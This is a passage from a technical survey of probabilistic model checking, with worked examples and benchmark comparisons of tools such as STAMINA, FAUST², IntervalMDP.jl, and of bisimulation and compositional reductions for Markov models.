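| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 0.000194 | 0.000292 | 0.000195 |
| 5 | 0.000196 | 0.000197 | 0.000195 |

Each row gives a proven interval for the long-run probability of state 2. If the starting state follows the long-run distribution, the chain still has that distribution after k steps, so the long-run probability of state 2 is a weighted average of the three numbers in the row and lies between the smallest and the largest. After five steps, the interval is 0.000195 to 0.000197, and the exact value is 2/10,202, or about 0.000196. The tool can ensure that the interval shrinks by choosing q slightly above the largest exit rate. The chain can then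 stay in any state for a step, so it cannot cycle with a fixed period.

This works if the system can get from any state to any other. If it can end up in one of several groups of states that it never leaves, the tool computes an interval for each group and weights it by the probability of reaching that group. The tool computes these probabilities with a sound method, such as interval iteration.

Solving a system of linear equations also gives a Markov chain's long-run probabilities, but according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, tools often use value iteration because it is faster. Stopping rules that guarantee a bound on the error are recent. Storm, mcsta and PET now return long-run averages with a stated error, and Storm can also compute them exactly using fractions. The survey compared three tools on 20 MDPs, and Storm was the fastest on 19. On the largest `consensus` case, with 104,576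 states, Storm took 5 seconds and PET took 75 minutes.

### A genetic switch with infinitely many states

Uniformization needs a finite matrix, but some CTMCs have infinitely many states. In a model of a living cell, each state records the number of molecules of each protein, which has no natural upper limit. Even when the model is made finite, decision diagrams often don't help, because the reaction rates depend on the molecule counts and so take many different values. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) reports that symbolic model checkers can run out of memory on a typical CTMC with only 73,000 states.

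Their tool, also called STAMINA, explores only the likely part of such a model. The partial exploration of MDPs in the previous section follows the same idea. STAMINA proceeds as follows:

1. Give the initial state an estimate of 1. Pass each state's estimate on to its successors in proportion to the embedded chain's probabilities.
2. Stop exploring at states whose estimate is below a threshold κ. Redirect their transitions to unexplored states into one artificial absorbing state.
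3. Use uniformization to compute the probability that the property holds in the explored part. This is the lower bound.
4. Add the probability of being in the artificial state at the deadline to get the upper bound.
5. If the interval is too wide, lower κ and explore further.

The estimates do not account for how long the system stays in each state, so they can be poor. Poor estimates affect only which states STAMINA keeps, and the interval is valid whichever states it leaves out, as in partial exploration.

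Neupane and colleagues tested the tool on a genetic toggle switch, a circuit that the chemical IPTG turns on. Without IPTG, the switch should stay off, so they computed an interval for the probability that it turns on by itself within 2,100 seconds, about one cell cycle of *E. coli*. With κ = 10⁻³, the interval was 0 to 0.6975, too wide to be useful. With κ = 10⁻⁹, it was 0.0131 to 0.0136, computed from only 4,820 states.

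They also compared STAMINA with INFAMY, an older tool that explores every path to the same depth. INFAMY's models had between 2 and 278 times as many states as STAMINA's, but the factor of 278 comes from a model of a server that polls 20 stations. *STAMINA in C++* (Jeppson, Volk and colleagues, 2023) points out that the property being checked already holds in that model's initial state. On a robot model and one of the two queueing networks, the factor was between 2.2 and 3.2.

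When a model contained a loop, the first version of STAMINA could underestimate the probability of reaching some states. If more probability reached a state after the tool had explored it, the tool did not pass the addition on to the state's successors. In *STAMINA 2.0*, Roberts, Neupane and colleagues changed the tool to pass a state's whole estimate to its successors and reset the state's own estimate to 0, so a second visit passes on only what has arrived since the first. They also lower κ in many small steps. On complex models, these changes cut running time and number of states by up to 90%.

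Jeppson and colleagues rewrote the tool to use Storm and applied it to a genetic circuit with three inputs. When the inputs change, the circuit's output should stay high, but it can briefly switch off. They computed the probability of this glitch for 12 changes of input, including these four:

| Input change | States explored | Probability of a glitch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 to 100 | 87,902 | 0.39505 to 0.39510 | 29 s |
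| 101 to 000 | 337,394 | 0.86442 to 0.86446 | 137 s |
| 011 to 101 | 2,234,057 | 0.9892 to 0.9903 | 38 min |
| 100 to 111 | 2,510,758 | 0.0165 to 0.0202 | 48 min |

The target was an interval no wider than 0.001, which the last two cases missed because the tool stops after ten rounds. With 16 rounds, the interval for the change from 100 to 111 narrowed to 0.00087, but the calculation took 79 minutes. An earlier version of the tool, which uses PRISM, gave slightly different intervals that overlapped the new ones in every case. *Stochastic Hazard Analysis of Genetic Circuits in iBioSim and STAMINA* also compared STAMINA's results for three designs of a circuit with simulations, and the comparison led to further improvements in the tool.

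A claim about a very rare failure would need an interval narrower than 10⁻⁷, which Jeppson and colleagues list as future work. Their current intervals also don't include error in the reaction rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that the correct model of such a system is available.

### Adding choices

If the engineer can choose which of two different components to repair first, the model becomes a continuous-time MDP or a Markov automaton. In some states of a Markov automaton, a random amount of time passes, as in a CTMC, and in others a policy picks an action immediately. Storm and mcsta accept Markov automata. Questions without a time limit still reduce to the embedded model, which is now an MDP.

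Time-bounded questions become harder because the best action can depend on the time left, and uniformization no longer gives the exact maximum. In the five-state game of the first section, the player's best chance of winning is 0.5 with two steps left and 0.54 with three. Suppose a random clock allows two or three steps with equal probability. The average of the two maxima is 0.52, but only a player who knows the number of steps in advance can achieve it. Otherwise, the player's best choice is to take the risky route at once, which wins with probability 0.5. The weighted sum of the maxima is therefore only an upper bound, which is still safe for a failure probability but can be too pessimistic.

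A direct solution is to divide the time into n short slices, assume at most one event in each, and allow a new choice in every slice. The probability of two or more events in a slice is at most (qt/n)²/2, so the total error is at most (qt)²/(2n). For the repairable system, where qt = 1,010, guaranteeing an error of at most one millionth this way would take about 510 billion slices, compared with 1,170 steps for the system without choices. Practical algorithms refine this scheme and need far fewer steps.

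## A controlled system with continuous state: finite abstractions with a known error

Every model so far has had a countable set of states, but a temperature, a speed or a position can take any value in a range. In *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015) point out that models with continuous states generally have no explicit solution, and that verifying them numerically is undecidable even for simple dynamics. Tools therefore compute with an abstraction, a finite model that approximates the continuous one, and bound the resulting error.

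Suppose a room's temperature has to stay between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps of a few minutes each. In each step, a controller switches the heater on, which raises the temperature by 0.3 degrees on average, or off, which lowers it by 0.3 degrees on average. Draughts and open doors add a normally distributed change with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. The tool has to find the highest probability with which a policy can keep the temperature in that range.

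### Four cells

Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, present a tool of that name, which builds the finite model as follows:

1. Divide the safe band into cells, and choose one point in each cell to represent it.
2. For each cell and each action, compute the probability that the next temperature lies in each of the cells if the current one is exactly the chosen point.
3. Add one absorbing state for all temperatures outside the band.
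4. Apply one Bellman update per time step, starting with the value 1 in every cell and 0 in the absorbing state.

With four cells of half a degree, the centre of the lowest cell is 19.25. From there, with the heater on, the next temperature is normally distributed with mean 19.55. The cell's upper edge, 19.5, is a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, so the next temperature falls below it with probability 0.4013. The lower edge, 19, is 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, and the next temperature falls below it with probability 0.0030. The room therefore stays in the lowest cell with probability 0.4013 − 0.0030 = 0.3983. The other probabilities follow in the same way.

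| Next temperature | Probability from 19.25, heater on |
|---|---|
| Below 19 | 0.0030 |
| 19 to 19.5 | 0.3983 |
| 19.5 to 20 | 0.5865 |
| 20 to 20.5 | 0.0122 |
| Above 20.5 | 0.000001 |

The best policy turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above. After ten updates, the finite model's probability of staying in the band is 0.9994 from the two inner cells and 0.9945 from the two outer ones.

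The second figure is wrong for part of its cell. If the room starts at exactly 19 degrees, the heater brings it to 19.3 on average, and noise takes it out of the band in the first step with probability 0.067. The chance of staying in the band for ten steps is therefore at most 0.933. The error arises because the finite model treats every temperature in the cell as 19.25.

### Where the classical error bound comes from

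The bound depends on how fast the distribution of the next temperature changes with the current one. Let h be a number such that moving the current temperature by d changes the probability density at every next temperature by at most h · d. Such a number is called a Lipschitz constant. Let L be the length of the safe band, δ the width of a cell and N the number of steps. The argument has three steps:

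1. Take two starting temperatures at a distance d, with the same heater setting. Their densities differ by at most h · d at each point of the band. The probability of staying safe afterwards is at most 1, so integrating over the band gives a difference of at most h · L · d between the two safety probabilities.
2. The finite model replaces the current temperature with the cell's chosen point, which is at most δ away. One replacement therefore changes the result by at most h · L · δ.
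3. The model makes this replacement in every step, and the errors add up to at most **N · h · L · δ**.

The choice of heater setting doesn't weaken the argument, because two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference between their corresponding options. If the band doesn't divide exactly into cells, the mismatch at the edges adds a further error.

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) gives h = 1/(σ²√(2πe)), the slope of the bell curve at its steepest point. In the example, h is about 6.05, so the error is at most 10 · 6.05 · 2 · δ = 121 · δ. With four cells, the bound is 60, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. An error of 0.01 requires cells 0.00008 degrees wide, or about 24,200 of them. The transition matrix for both heater settings then has about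 1.2 billion entries and takes 9.4 GB. Soudjani and colleagues tested the same band length, noise and horizon with a permitted error of 0.2 and needed about 1,200 cells, which matches the formula.

The number of cells needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the bound is useless for an unlimited horizon. It is also proportional to 1/σ², so halving the noise quadruples the number of cells, even though the room becomes easier to control.

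If the model has choices, FAUST² doubles the bound and adds a term for dividing a continuous range of controls into cells. The bound doubles because the computed maximum may be off by the error and the real room may do worse than the computed value by the same amount, so the policy may fall short of the best one by twice the error.

### Local constants and adaptive grids

The classical bound assumes that the density changes at its steepest rate everywhere in the band, although the bell curve is nearly flat over most of it. FAUST² can use a separate constant for each pair of cells instead. In the example, this reduces the number of cells needed for an error of 0.01 from 24,200 to about 8,000.

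The tool can also adapt the grid. It starts with a few large cells, computes the error each one contributes, and splits those with the largest error until the total falls below the permitted value. This gives fewer cells, but computing the grid takes longer.

In their case study, Soudjani and colleagues modelled one room whose air temperature is controlled with cooling water, using two continuous variables. They used three time steps and a permitted error of 0.5. For two rooms, with three variables, they set the permitted error to 12 so that the cells would be visible in a plot. Both settings are for demonstration, since an error of 0.5 hardly restricts a probability and an error of 12 doesn't restrict it at all.

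### Intervals instead of a separate error bound

An interval MDP includes the error in the model. Volk and colleagues used one to represent a die with uncertain probabilities, but here the uncertainty is about where the temperature lies within its cell. For each cell, action and successor, the tool computes the lowest and highest transition probability over all points in the cell.

From the cell between 19.5 and 20 degrees, with the heater on, the next temperature averages between 19.8 and 20.3. The intervals are:

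| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the band | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |
| 19 to 19.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0668 |
| 19.5 to 20 | 0.0668 | 0.7745 |
| 20 to 20.5 | 0.1584 | 0.7887 |
| 20.5 to 21 | 0.0002 | 0.1584 |

The tool then runs value iteration against an imaginary opponent, who picks the worst distribution the intervals allow in each step. This is called robust value iteration. After one update, the lower bound is 0.9332 for the two outer cells and 0.9998 for the two inner ones. The second update for this cell goes as follows:

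1. Give every successor its lowest probability. These add up to 0.2255, which leaves 0.7745 to distribute.
2. Sort the successors by value, worst first. The state outside the band comes first, then the two outer cells, then the two inner ones.
3. Raise each successor in turn to its highest probability until nothing is left. The state outside the band gets another 0.0002, the cell from 19 to 19.5 gets 0.0668 and the cell from 20.5 to 21 gets 0.1582. The remaining 0.5493 goes to the inner cells.
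4. Take the average. The outer cells now have a total probability of 0.2252 and the inner cells 0.7746, so the new value is 0.2252 · 0.9332 + 0.7746 · 0.9998 ≈ 0.985.

The tool does this for each heater setting and keeps the higher result. Filling the successors in order gives the exact minimum, because at most one successor ends up strictly between its limits. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) states that all extreme distributions of such intervals have this form.

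To get an upper bound for the same policy, the tool fills the successors from best to worst. After ten updates, the probability of staying in the band lies between 0.756 and 1 from any temperature in the inner cells, and between 0.635 and 1 from any in the outer cells. These bounds hold for the real room without an additional error term. The classical bound would need about 1,000 cells to prove as much about the inner cells.

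The same construction works for neural network controllers. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses boxes of states to bound the probability of failure from above. Interval MDPs also appear in proposals to certify AI systems against a world model.

### Sound bounds that are too loose

The lower bound of 0.756 is far below the 0.9994 that the chosen points suggested, and much of the difference arises because the opponent can combine probabilities from different temperatures. In the worked update, it gave the cell from 19 to 19.5 a probability of 0.0668, which is only possible if the room is at exactly 19.5 degrees, and the cell from 20.5 to 21 a probability of 0.1584, which requires exactly 20 degrees. No single temperature gives both probabilities, so this distribution can't occur in the real room.

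The opponent also chooses again at every step. A room that has just entered the outer cell is usually not at its edge, but the calculation puts it at exactly 19 degrees each time, where the risk of leaving the band is highest. This pessimism accumulates over ten steps. Smaller cells reduce it because their intervals are narrower.

A low lower bound alone is not evidence that a system is dangerous, because the cause may be the controller or the grid. The upper bound distinguishes the two cases. If both bounds are low, the controller is bad. If the lower bound is near 0 and the upper bound is near 1, the result is inconclusive, and only a finer grid or a better abstraction can help.

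### From one variable to six

A grid with 100 cells per axis has a million cells in three dimensions and a trillion in six. Storing one eight-byte number per cell in six dimensions would take 8 terabytes. The transitions take even more space. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) explains that an ordinary interval MDP stores two numbers for every pair of cells and every action, which comes to 16 terabytes for three dimensions and a single action. Even 100 cells per axis is a coarse grid, since the classical error bound for 100 cells in the one-room example is 2.4.

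Systems with several variables often have structure that a tool can use. Soudjani and colleagues tested a chain of variables in which each one depends only on itself and the one before it, with independent noise. They stored a small table for each variable, giving the distribution of its next value, and multiplied the tables when they needed a joint probability. They also derived an error bound that adds the variables' contributions, whereas the classical bound multiplies them.

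| For an error of 0.2, four variables, ten steps | Uniform grid, classical bound | Separate tables and new bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per axis | 290,000 | 8,500 |
| Stored probabilities | 4.8 × 10⁴³ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |

The saving is large, but the problem is still too big to solve in practice. Soudjani and colleagues report that the new method needs about 8 GB of storage, but its 1.8 trillion entries take about 14 TB at eight bytes each. The list of values, with one entry for each combination of the four variables, adds 5 × 10¹⁵ entries. At a trillion operations per second, the computation would take about 110 years. With two variables, the same method needs 1.9 trillion operations, or about two seconds at that speed.

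### Decoupled intervals

Newer tools apply the idea of separate tables to interval MDPs. If the noise on each axis is independent, the probability of landing in a box is the product of the probabilities of landing in the right interval on each axis, so an orthogonally decoupled interval MDP stores one list of intervals per axis. In a model of two rooms with 100 cells each, an ordinary interval MDP needs up to 10,000 successor intervals for each cell and action, compared with about 200 for a decoupled one. The opponent must also choose a distribution for each axis separately, which tightens the bounds by removing some of the impossible distributions.

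The largest example in the newest competition report, the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), is a heating system with seven variables, in which the first temperature has to stay within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. IntervalMDP.jl, a Julia package, divided the space into 4.9 million cells, with eight heater settings. Storing the intervals in full would take about 3 petabytes, but the decoupled version took 781 MB and was built in 6 seconds. Solving it took another 2.2 hours, and the lower bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ in every cell, with an upper bound near 1. The cells were far too large to prove anything useful, with only eight per axis on five of the seven axes.

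Graphics processors shorten the solving time. *IntervalMDP.jl* can run on one, and *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), the paper that introduced the package, compares it with the two other tools its authors knew of for value iteration on interval MDPs. On the largest of 35 models, which have up to tens of millions of transition probabilities, the times were:

| Tool | Time for the largest model |
|---|---|
| IntervalMDP.jl on a graphics processor | 30 s |
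| IntervalMDP.jl on an ordinary processor | 372 s |
| PRISM | 1,235 s |
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 s |

The graphics processor was an old one with 6 GB of memory. On small models, the overhead of starting it outweighed the gain. Memory usually limits these tools, and a graphics processor generally has less of it than the main system, so the speedup helps only with models that fit in the processor's memory.

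### Fewer variables, or no cells

SySCoRe, a MATLAB toolbox, removes variables before it builds a grid. It looks for a smaller model that stays close to the original when the same noise drives both, and it proves bounds on the distance between the two models and on how often they exceed that distance. The tool then subtracts the possible difference from the result. Its error doesn't grow linearly with the horizon, so the bounds can remain useful even without a time limit.

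SySCoRe used a two-variable model of the seven-variable heating system. It needed 9 million cells, 71 seconds and 5.3 GB of memory on a laptop-class processor, and the highest lower bound over all starting points was 0.973. Abate and colleagues warn that the published implementations of this benchmark disagree about its equations, so the two tools may not have solved exactly the same problem, but that would not easily explain the difference between 0.973 and less than 10⁻¹⁰. Most of the difference probably comes from the grid, since 9 million cells in two dimensions are 3,000 per axis.

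PRoTECT searches for a polynomial, called a barrier certificate, instead of using cells. The polynomial must be small at the possible starting points, large in the unsafe region, and rise very little per step on average. A run therefore rarely reaches the unsafe region, and the polynomial's values bound the probability that it does. For a model of one heated room that has to stay between 17 and 23 °C, PRoTECT proved a safety probability of at least 0.999 in 0.1 seconds. For a model with three variables in a chain, it proved a lower bound of 0.75 in 32 seconds. The method requires polynomial dynamics, and the search may fail even if the system is safe.

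A more modest correction is to keep the grid and tighten the requirement. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) computes only with paths that start at cell centres, but requires them to keep a fixed distance from every constraint. If that distance is large enough, paths that start elsewhere in the same cell also satisfy the constraints.

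### Abstractions from data

All these methods need the distribution of the next state, which an engineer may not know. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* describes how to build the intervals from measurements in two situations.

If the system is linear with known coefficients, only the noise is unknown. The noise doesn't depend on the state, so the same measurements can be used for every cell. If the dynamics are nonlinear and unknown, the method again needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the dynamics can change with the state. With this limit, measurements at some points also give information about the points between them.

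The resulting guarantee is weaker because it holds only with a certain confidence in the sample. It also depends on the same assumptions. Measurements can show that an assumed limit on the rate of change is too low, but they can't prove that it is high enough, since the system may change abruptly at an unmeasured point.

### Four tools in the friendly competition

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) runs a yearly "friendly competition" in which teams solve shared benchmarks. The stochastic category did not run in 2024, and *ARCH26* (2026), this year's proceedings, appears to contain no report from it, so the 2025 report is the newest.

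| Tool | What it builds | Most recent new benchmark in the report |
|---|---|---|
| FAUST² | Markov chain or MDP, with a separate error bound | 2020 |
| StocHy | Finite models of systems with continuous variables and discrete modes | 2020 |
| IMPaCT | Interval MDP with intervals for every pair of cells | 2025 |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Interval MDP, decoupled where possible | 2025 |

*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) still counted StocHy among the current tools, but neither StocHy nor FAUST² took part in 2025, so the report does not compare them with the newer tools on the same computer.

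IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl both took part for the first time. The times below include building the model.

| Benchmark | Tool | Cells | Memory for transitions | Time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, 2 variables | IMPaCT | 1,681 | 8.8 GB | 23 min | not reported |
| Patrol robot, 2 variables | IntervalMDP.jl | 1,681 | 0.39 GB | 20 s | 99.98% on average |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | IMPaCT | 7,938 | 7.4 GB | 52 min | not reported |
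| Heating, 4 variables | IMPaCT | 1,225 | 48 MB | 9 s | not reported |
| Heating, 4 variables | IntervalMDP.jl | 1,225 | 2.4 MB | 0.2 s | at most 8.1% |
| Vehicle, 7 variables | IntervalMDP.jl | 157,500 | 3.0 GB | 31 h | 0 |

The robot example comes closest to a direct comparison, because both tools used the same grid and the same 441 control settings. IntervalMDP.jl used less than a twentieth of the memory and took about a seventieth of the time, on a considerably older processor. The noise in the robot's two coordinates is independent, which suits decoupling. For the heating system, the two teams chose different temperature ranges, so the models match only in size.

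IMPaCT has a stricter stopping rule. It uses interval iteration and stops when the result for its finite model is accurate to one millionth. But it doesn't first search the graph for states in which a run can get stuck. In a package delivery task, it took 691 seconds to compute the controller for the outward trip and 20 seconds for the return trip, on grids of the same size. Abate and colleagues attribute the longer time to states in which a run can get stuck.

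The report gives no probabilities for IMPaCT, so a reader can't tell whether its bounds were tight enough to use. The bounds from IntervalMDP.jl were tight for the robot but loose elsewhere. For an anaesthesia system with three variables and 4,800 cells, the lower bound was 99.98% in the best cell, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 66 percentage points.

The 31-hour computation for the vehicle with seven variables gave a lower bound of exactly 0 because no grid cell lay entirely inside the target region. A run that ends in a cell only partly inside the target doesn't count as a success, since the opponent can place it in the part outside the target. A quick check of the grid against the target would have shown this before the computation started.

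## A system assembled from repeated parts: merging equivalent states and checking parts separately

A tool can save memory by using repetition as well as independent noise. In the poll of twelve professors, suppose that each one notices the email with probability 0.3 and finishes with probability 0.8. The chance that all of them finish in time then depends only on how many are Away, Doodling and Done. Three counts that add up to 12 can take 91 combinations, so 91 states replace 531,441, and 1,820 transitions replace 244 million. For twenty professors, 231 states replace 3.5 billion.

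### Merging equivalent states

The general notion behind this saving is bisimulation. A grouping of the states is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions:

1. Either both are target states or neither is.
2. For every action in s, there is an action in t that leads into each group with the same total probability, and the same holds with s and t exchanged.

For expected rewards, s and t must also have the same reward. A tool looks for the grouping with the fewest groups and turns each group into one state. The standard method, partition refinement, starts with groups that are too large and splits them:

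1. Put the target states in one group and all other states in another.
2. For each state and action, add up the probabilities of moving into each group.
3. Split every group whose states differ in these sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group splits.

For two identical professors, let A stand for Away, D for Doodling and F for finished. The target is FF.

| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| Start | {FF}, {AA, AD, DA, DD, AF, FA, DF, FD} |
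| After round 1 | {FF}, {DD}, {DF, FD}, {AA, AD, DA, AF, FA} |
| After round 2 | {FF}, {DD}, {DF, FD}, {AA}, {AD, DA}, {AF, FA} |

The first round separates states by their probability of moving to FF, which is 0.64 for DD, 0.8 for DF and FD, and 0 for the other states. In the second round, AA separates from the group with probability 0 because it is the only state there that can move to DD. AD and DA separate from AF and FA because they move into {DF, FD} with probability 0.24 rather than 0.3. The third round splits no groups, so the nine states reduce to six.

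The saving depends on professors having exactly equal probabilities. If six professors share one pair of probabilities and the other six share another, 784 states remain. If all twelve differ, usually no two states merge. A modeller can then give everyone the lowest value of each probability, and the small model gives a lower bound on the chance that all finish. For the two professors in the earlier example, who both finish within three steps with probability 0.13056, this bound is only 0.065.

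### Whether merging saves time

Value iteration solves the unreduced Orchard game in 0.015 seconds, so Storm's 95% reduction can save little time. Hartmanns and colleagues used Storm to merge equivalent states in their 80 benchmark cases, before plain value iteration and before policy iteration with exact fractions. In almost every case, finding the equivalent states took longer than the time saved by solving the smaller model.

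One likely reason is that each round of partition refinement goes through the transitions, much like a Bellman update, and some models have nothing to merge. No two states of the two-armed chain can merge, because bisimilar states always have the same probability of reaching the goal and every state in this chain has a different one.

Merging can be more useful when it shrinks a model for a slower algorithm. In an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, Storm built the 11,475 states of a Markov automaton that models an attack on Bitcoin, merged them into 7,551 and wrote the result to a file, all in under 3 seconds. mcsta then solved a time-bounded query in 13 seconds, while Storm's own algorithm had not produced a result after two minutes. Most of the speedup probably came from changing the algorithm, since merging removed only a third of the states.

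A reduction that takes less computation keeps only the essential states. A state s dominates a state t if every action in t leads only to s or to states that s dominates. In the earlier loop of two states, s and t, the only action in t leads back to s, so a tool can remove t and redirect transitions to s. A tool can also remove the intermediate states when two processes each take an independent step and both orders end in the same state. Every policy reaches this final state with probability 1, so the intermediate states have the same value as the final state, provided that none of them is a target.

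Hartmanns and colleagues tested this reduction with value iteration in mcsta. It made many of the 80 cases significantly faster, but mcsta solved one fewer case with it. Many of the models have far fewer essential states than non-essential ones.

More powerful reductions exist, but tools rarely offer them. One such reduction uses the graph to find pairs of states where the first is never worse than the second, whatever the probabilities. Finding all such pairs is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known. Partial order reduction keeps one of the many orders in which independent steps can happen. Prototypes of it have shrunk some models considerably, but no widely used probabilistic model checker includes it.

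### Shortcuts for a single question

Merging bisimilar states preserves the answer to every LTL formula about the states' labels. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) removes more states from Markov chains by preserving the answer to only one formula.

Their example uses the formula `G (a => F b)`, which requires every request `a` to be eventually followed by a grant `b`. The automaton for the formula has two memory values, which record whether a request is open. A request followed by a grant leaves the memory in the same state as a grant alone, so one transition labelled `b` can replace both steps. A grant followed by a request can't be shortened to a request, because the automaton has to record that a grant occurred.

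In the chain, state s1 has a request transition to s4 with probability 0.4, and s4 always moves to s5 with a grant. A direct transition from s1 to s5 with probability 0.4 makes s4 unnecessary. State s1 then leads to s2, s3 or s5 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. State s5 returns to s1 with probability 0.3, and this transition can be replaced by transitions from s5 to s2, s3 and s5 itself with probabilities 0.15, 0.03 and 0.12. Changing the transition from the initial state in the same way makes s1 unnecessary too. Four of the six states remain, whereas bisimulation would merge none.

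The tool tries to remove each state once. It follows the paths through the state until each path's labels reduce to a single label, for up to three steps in the main experiments, and keeps the state if this fails on any path. Removing a state with i incoming and j outgoing transitions can add up to i · j new transitions, which can make the model harder to solve. The table shows one formula for each of four models, with times in seconds.

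| Model | States | States removed | Storm alone | New workflow, shortcutting off | New workflow, shortcutting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable circuits (NAND) | 18,826,082 | 10,946,130 | 1,055 | 1,065 | 493 |
| Crowds protocol | 359,622 | 87,360 | 16.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Contract signing | 115,710 | 1,023 | 6.74 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Leader election | 4,244 | 17 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Matsumoto and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 18 times over Storm, reached in the contract-signing case. Their table shows that shortcutting contributed nothing to it. The speed-up came entirely from the rest of the new workflow, which itself builds the product with the automaton and passes Storm a model with at most two labels. In the leader election model, removing 17 states raised the number of transitions in the product from 5,268 to 132,103. The clear success for shortcutting is the circuit model,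 where it halved the time, while bisimulation saved less than 1% in the same workflow. The method doesn't yet cover MDPs, and the tool needs a complete list of the chain's transitions as input.

### Two rooms with two doors

All these reductions start from the whole model. A tool can avoid building it if the system consists of parts with few connections, such as rooms joined by doors. In a string diagram, each part is a box with entrances and exits, and wires join the exits of one box to the entrances of others. The tool analyses each box separately and then needs only the results at the wires to analyse the whole system.

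Suppose a robot starts in room 1, which has a north door and a south door into room 2. Inside room 1, the robot can get stuck. Three of its policies matter:

| Route in room 1 | Leaves by the north door | Leaves by the south door | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Southern | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

No single route is best, because the value of each door depends on room 2. The tool keeps the Pareto curve, the set of exit-probability pairs where no policy can raise one probability without lowering the other. Here the curve consists of the three points and the straight lines between them. The robot can get anywhere along those lines by choosing between routes at random.

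To find the curve, the tool assigns a reward to each door and maximises the expected reward, which is an ordinary MDP problem inside the room. Rewarding only the north door gives the northern route, and rewarding only the south door gives the southern one. With a reward of 1 for each door, both routes score 0.9, but the middle route scores 0.95 and becomes a new point. The tool then tries the rewards at which neighbouring points tie (0.35 and 0.3 for the first pair, 0.25 and 0.3 for the second). No policy beats the tied points, so the curve is complete after five optimisations.

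In room 2, a robot that enters from the north can take a bold route, which reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise gets stuck. It can also take a careful one, which reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and returns to the start of room 1 with probability 0.4. From the south, it reaches the goal with probability 0.4 and returns to room 1 with probability 0.55. Let v be the maximum probability of reaching the goal from the start of room 1, and let x and y be the same from the north and south entrances of room 2. Then

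x = max(0.7, 0.5 + 0.4v), y = 0.4 + 0.55v,

v = max(0.8x + 0.1y, 0.5x + 0.45y, 0.2x + 0.7y).

Starting with v = 0, the first pass gives x = 0.7 and y = 0.4, so the northern route looks best and v rises to 0.6. The second pass gives x = 0.74 and y = 0.73, so the middle route is now best and v rises to 0.6985. The values converge to v ≈ 0.778, with the middle route in room 1 and the careful route in room 2. Each pass handles three numbers, even if each room has 10,000 cells. The passes are a form of value iteration, so they need a sound stopping rule too.

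The saving grows with repetition. A building with 100 rooms of 10,000 cells each has a million states, but if there are only four types of room, the tool analyses 40,000 states, once for each set of rewards. If the owner rebuilds one room, the tool recomputes only that room's curves.

The curves can be hard to compute, because each entrance needs its own curve, with one dimension per exit. Trying every combination of rewards that adds up to 1, in steps of a tenth, takes 11 optimisations for two exits, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. A tool can stop early with two approximate curves, one below the true curve and one above it. Using each in turn gives a lower and an upper bound on the answer, but the gap between them may be wide.

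### Solving blocks only as needed

A tool can do without curves by solving each part only for the exit values that currently apply. SHARP, an extension of PRISM by Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026), in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*, works this way:

1. Divide the states into blocks, for example by dividing a warehouse floor into 8 × 8 rectangles.
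2. Solve each block by value iteration, with the values of neighbouring states outside it fixed at their current estimates.
3. Solve a block again if those outside values have changed by more than a threshold.
4. Split a block into smaller ones if the values inside it differ too much.
5. Stop when no block needs solving or splitting and the values have settled. Each state keeps the action that its own block chose.

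The table compares SHARP with plain value iteration in PRISM's explicit engine.

| Model | States | PRISM | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with several walls, maximum probability | 1.05 million | 46.6 s | 40.8 s |
| Warehouse with several walls, expected steps | 1.05 million | 118 s | 66 s |
| Sixteen arenas, completed in sequence | 788,000 | 296 s | 153 s |
| `consensus` | 22,000 | 0.74 s | 5.4 s |
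| Wireless network (`wlan3`) | 97,000 | 0.05 s | 5.3 s |

On the two warehouse models, SHARP needed 17 to 19 GB of memory, about three times as much as PRISM. It therefore saves time on some models that PRISM can already handle, but doesn't make it possible to check larger ones. Evangelidis and colleagues did not compare SHARP with Storm, because Storm's different programming language and data structures would have made the comparison less clear.

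The reported warehouse times come from the fastest settings, which never split a block. In a separate test, the blocks didn't line up with the walls and each block had a limited number of iterations. There, one more level of splitting reduced the error from 21.6% to 0.04%.

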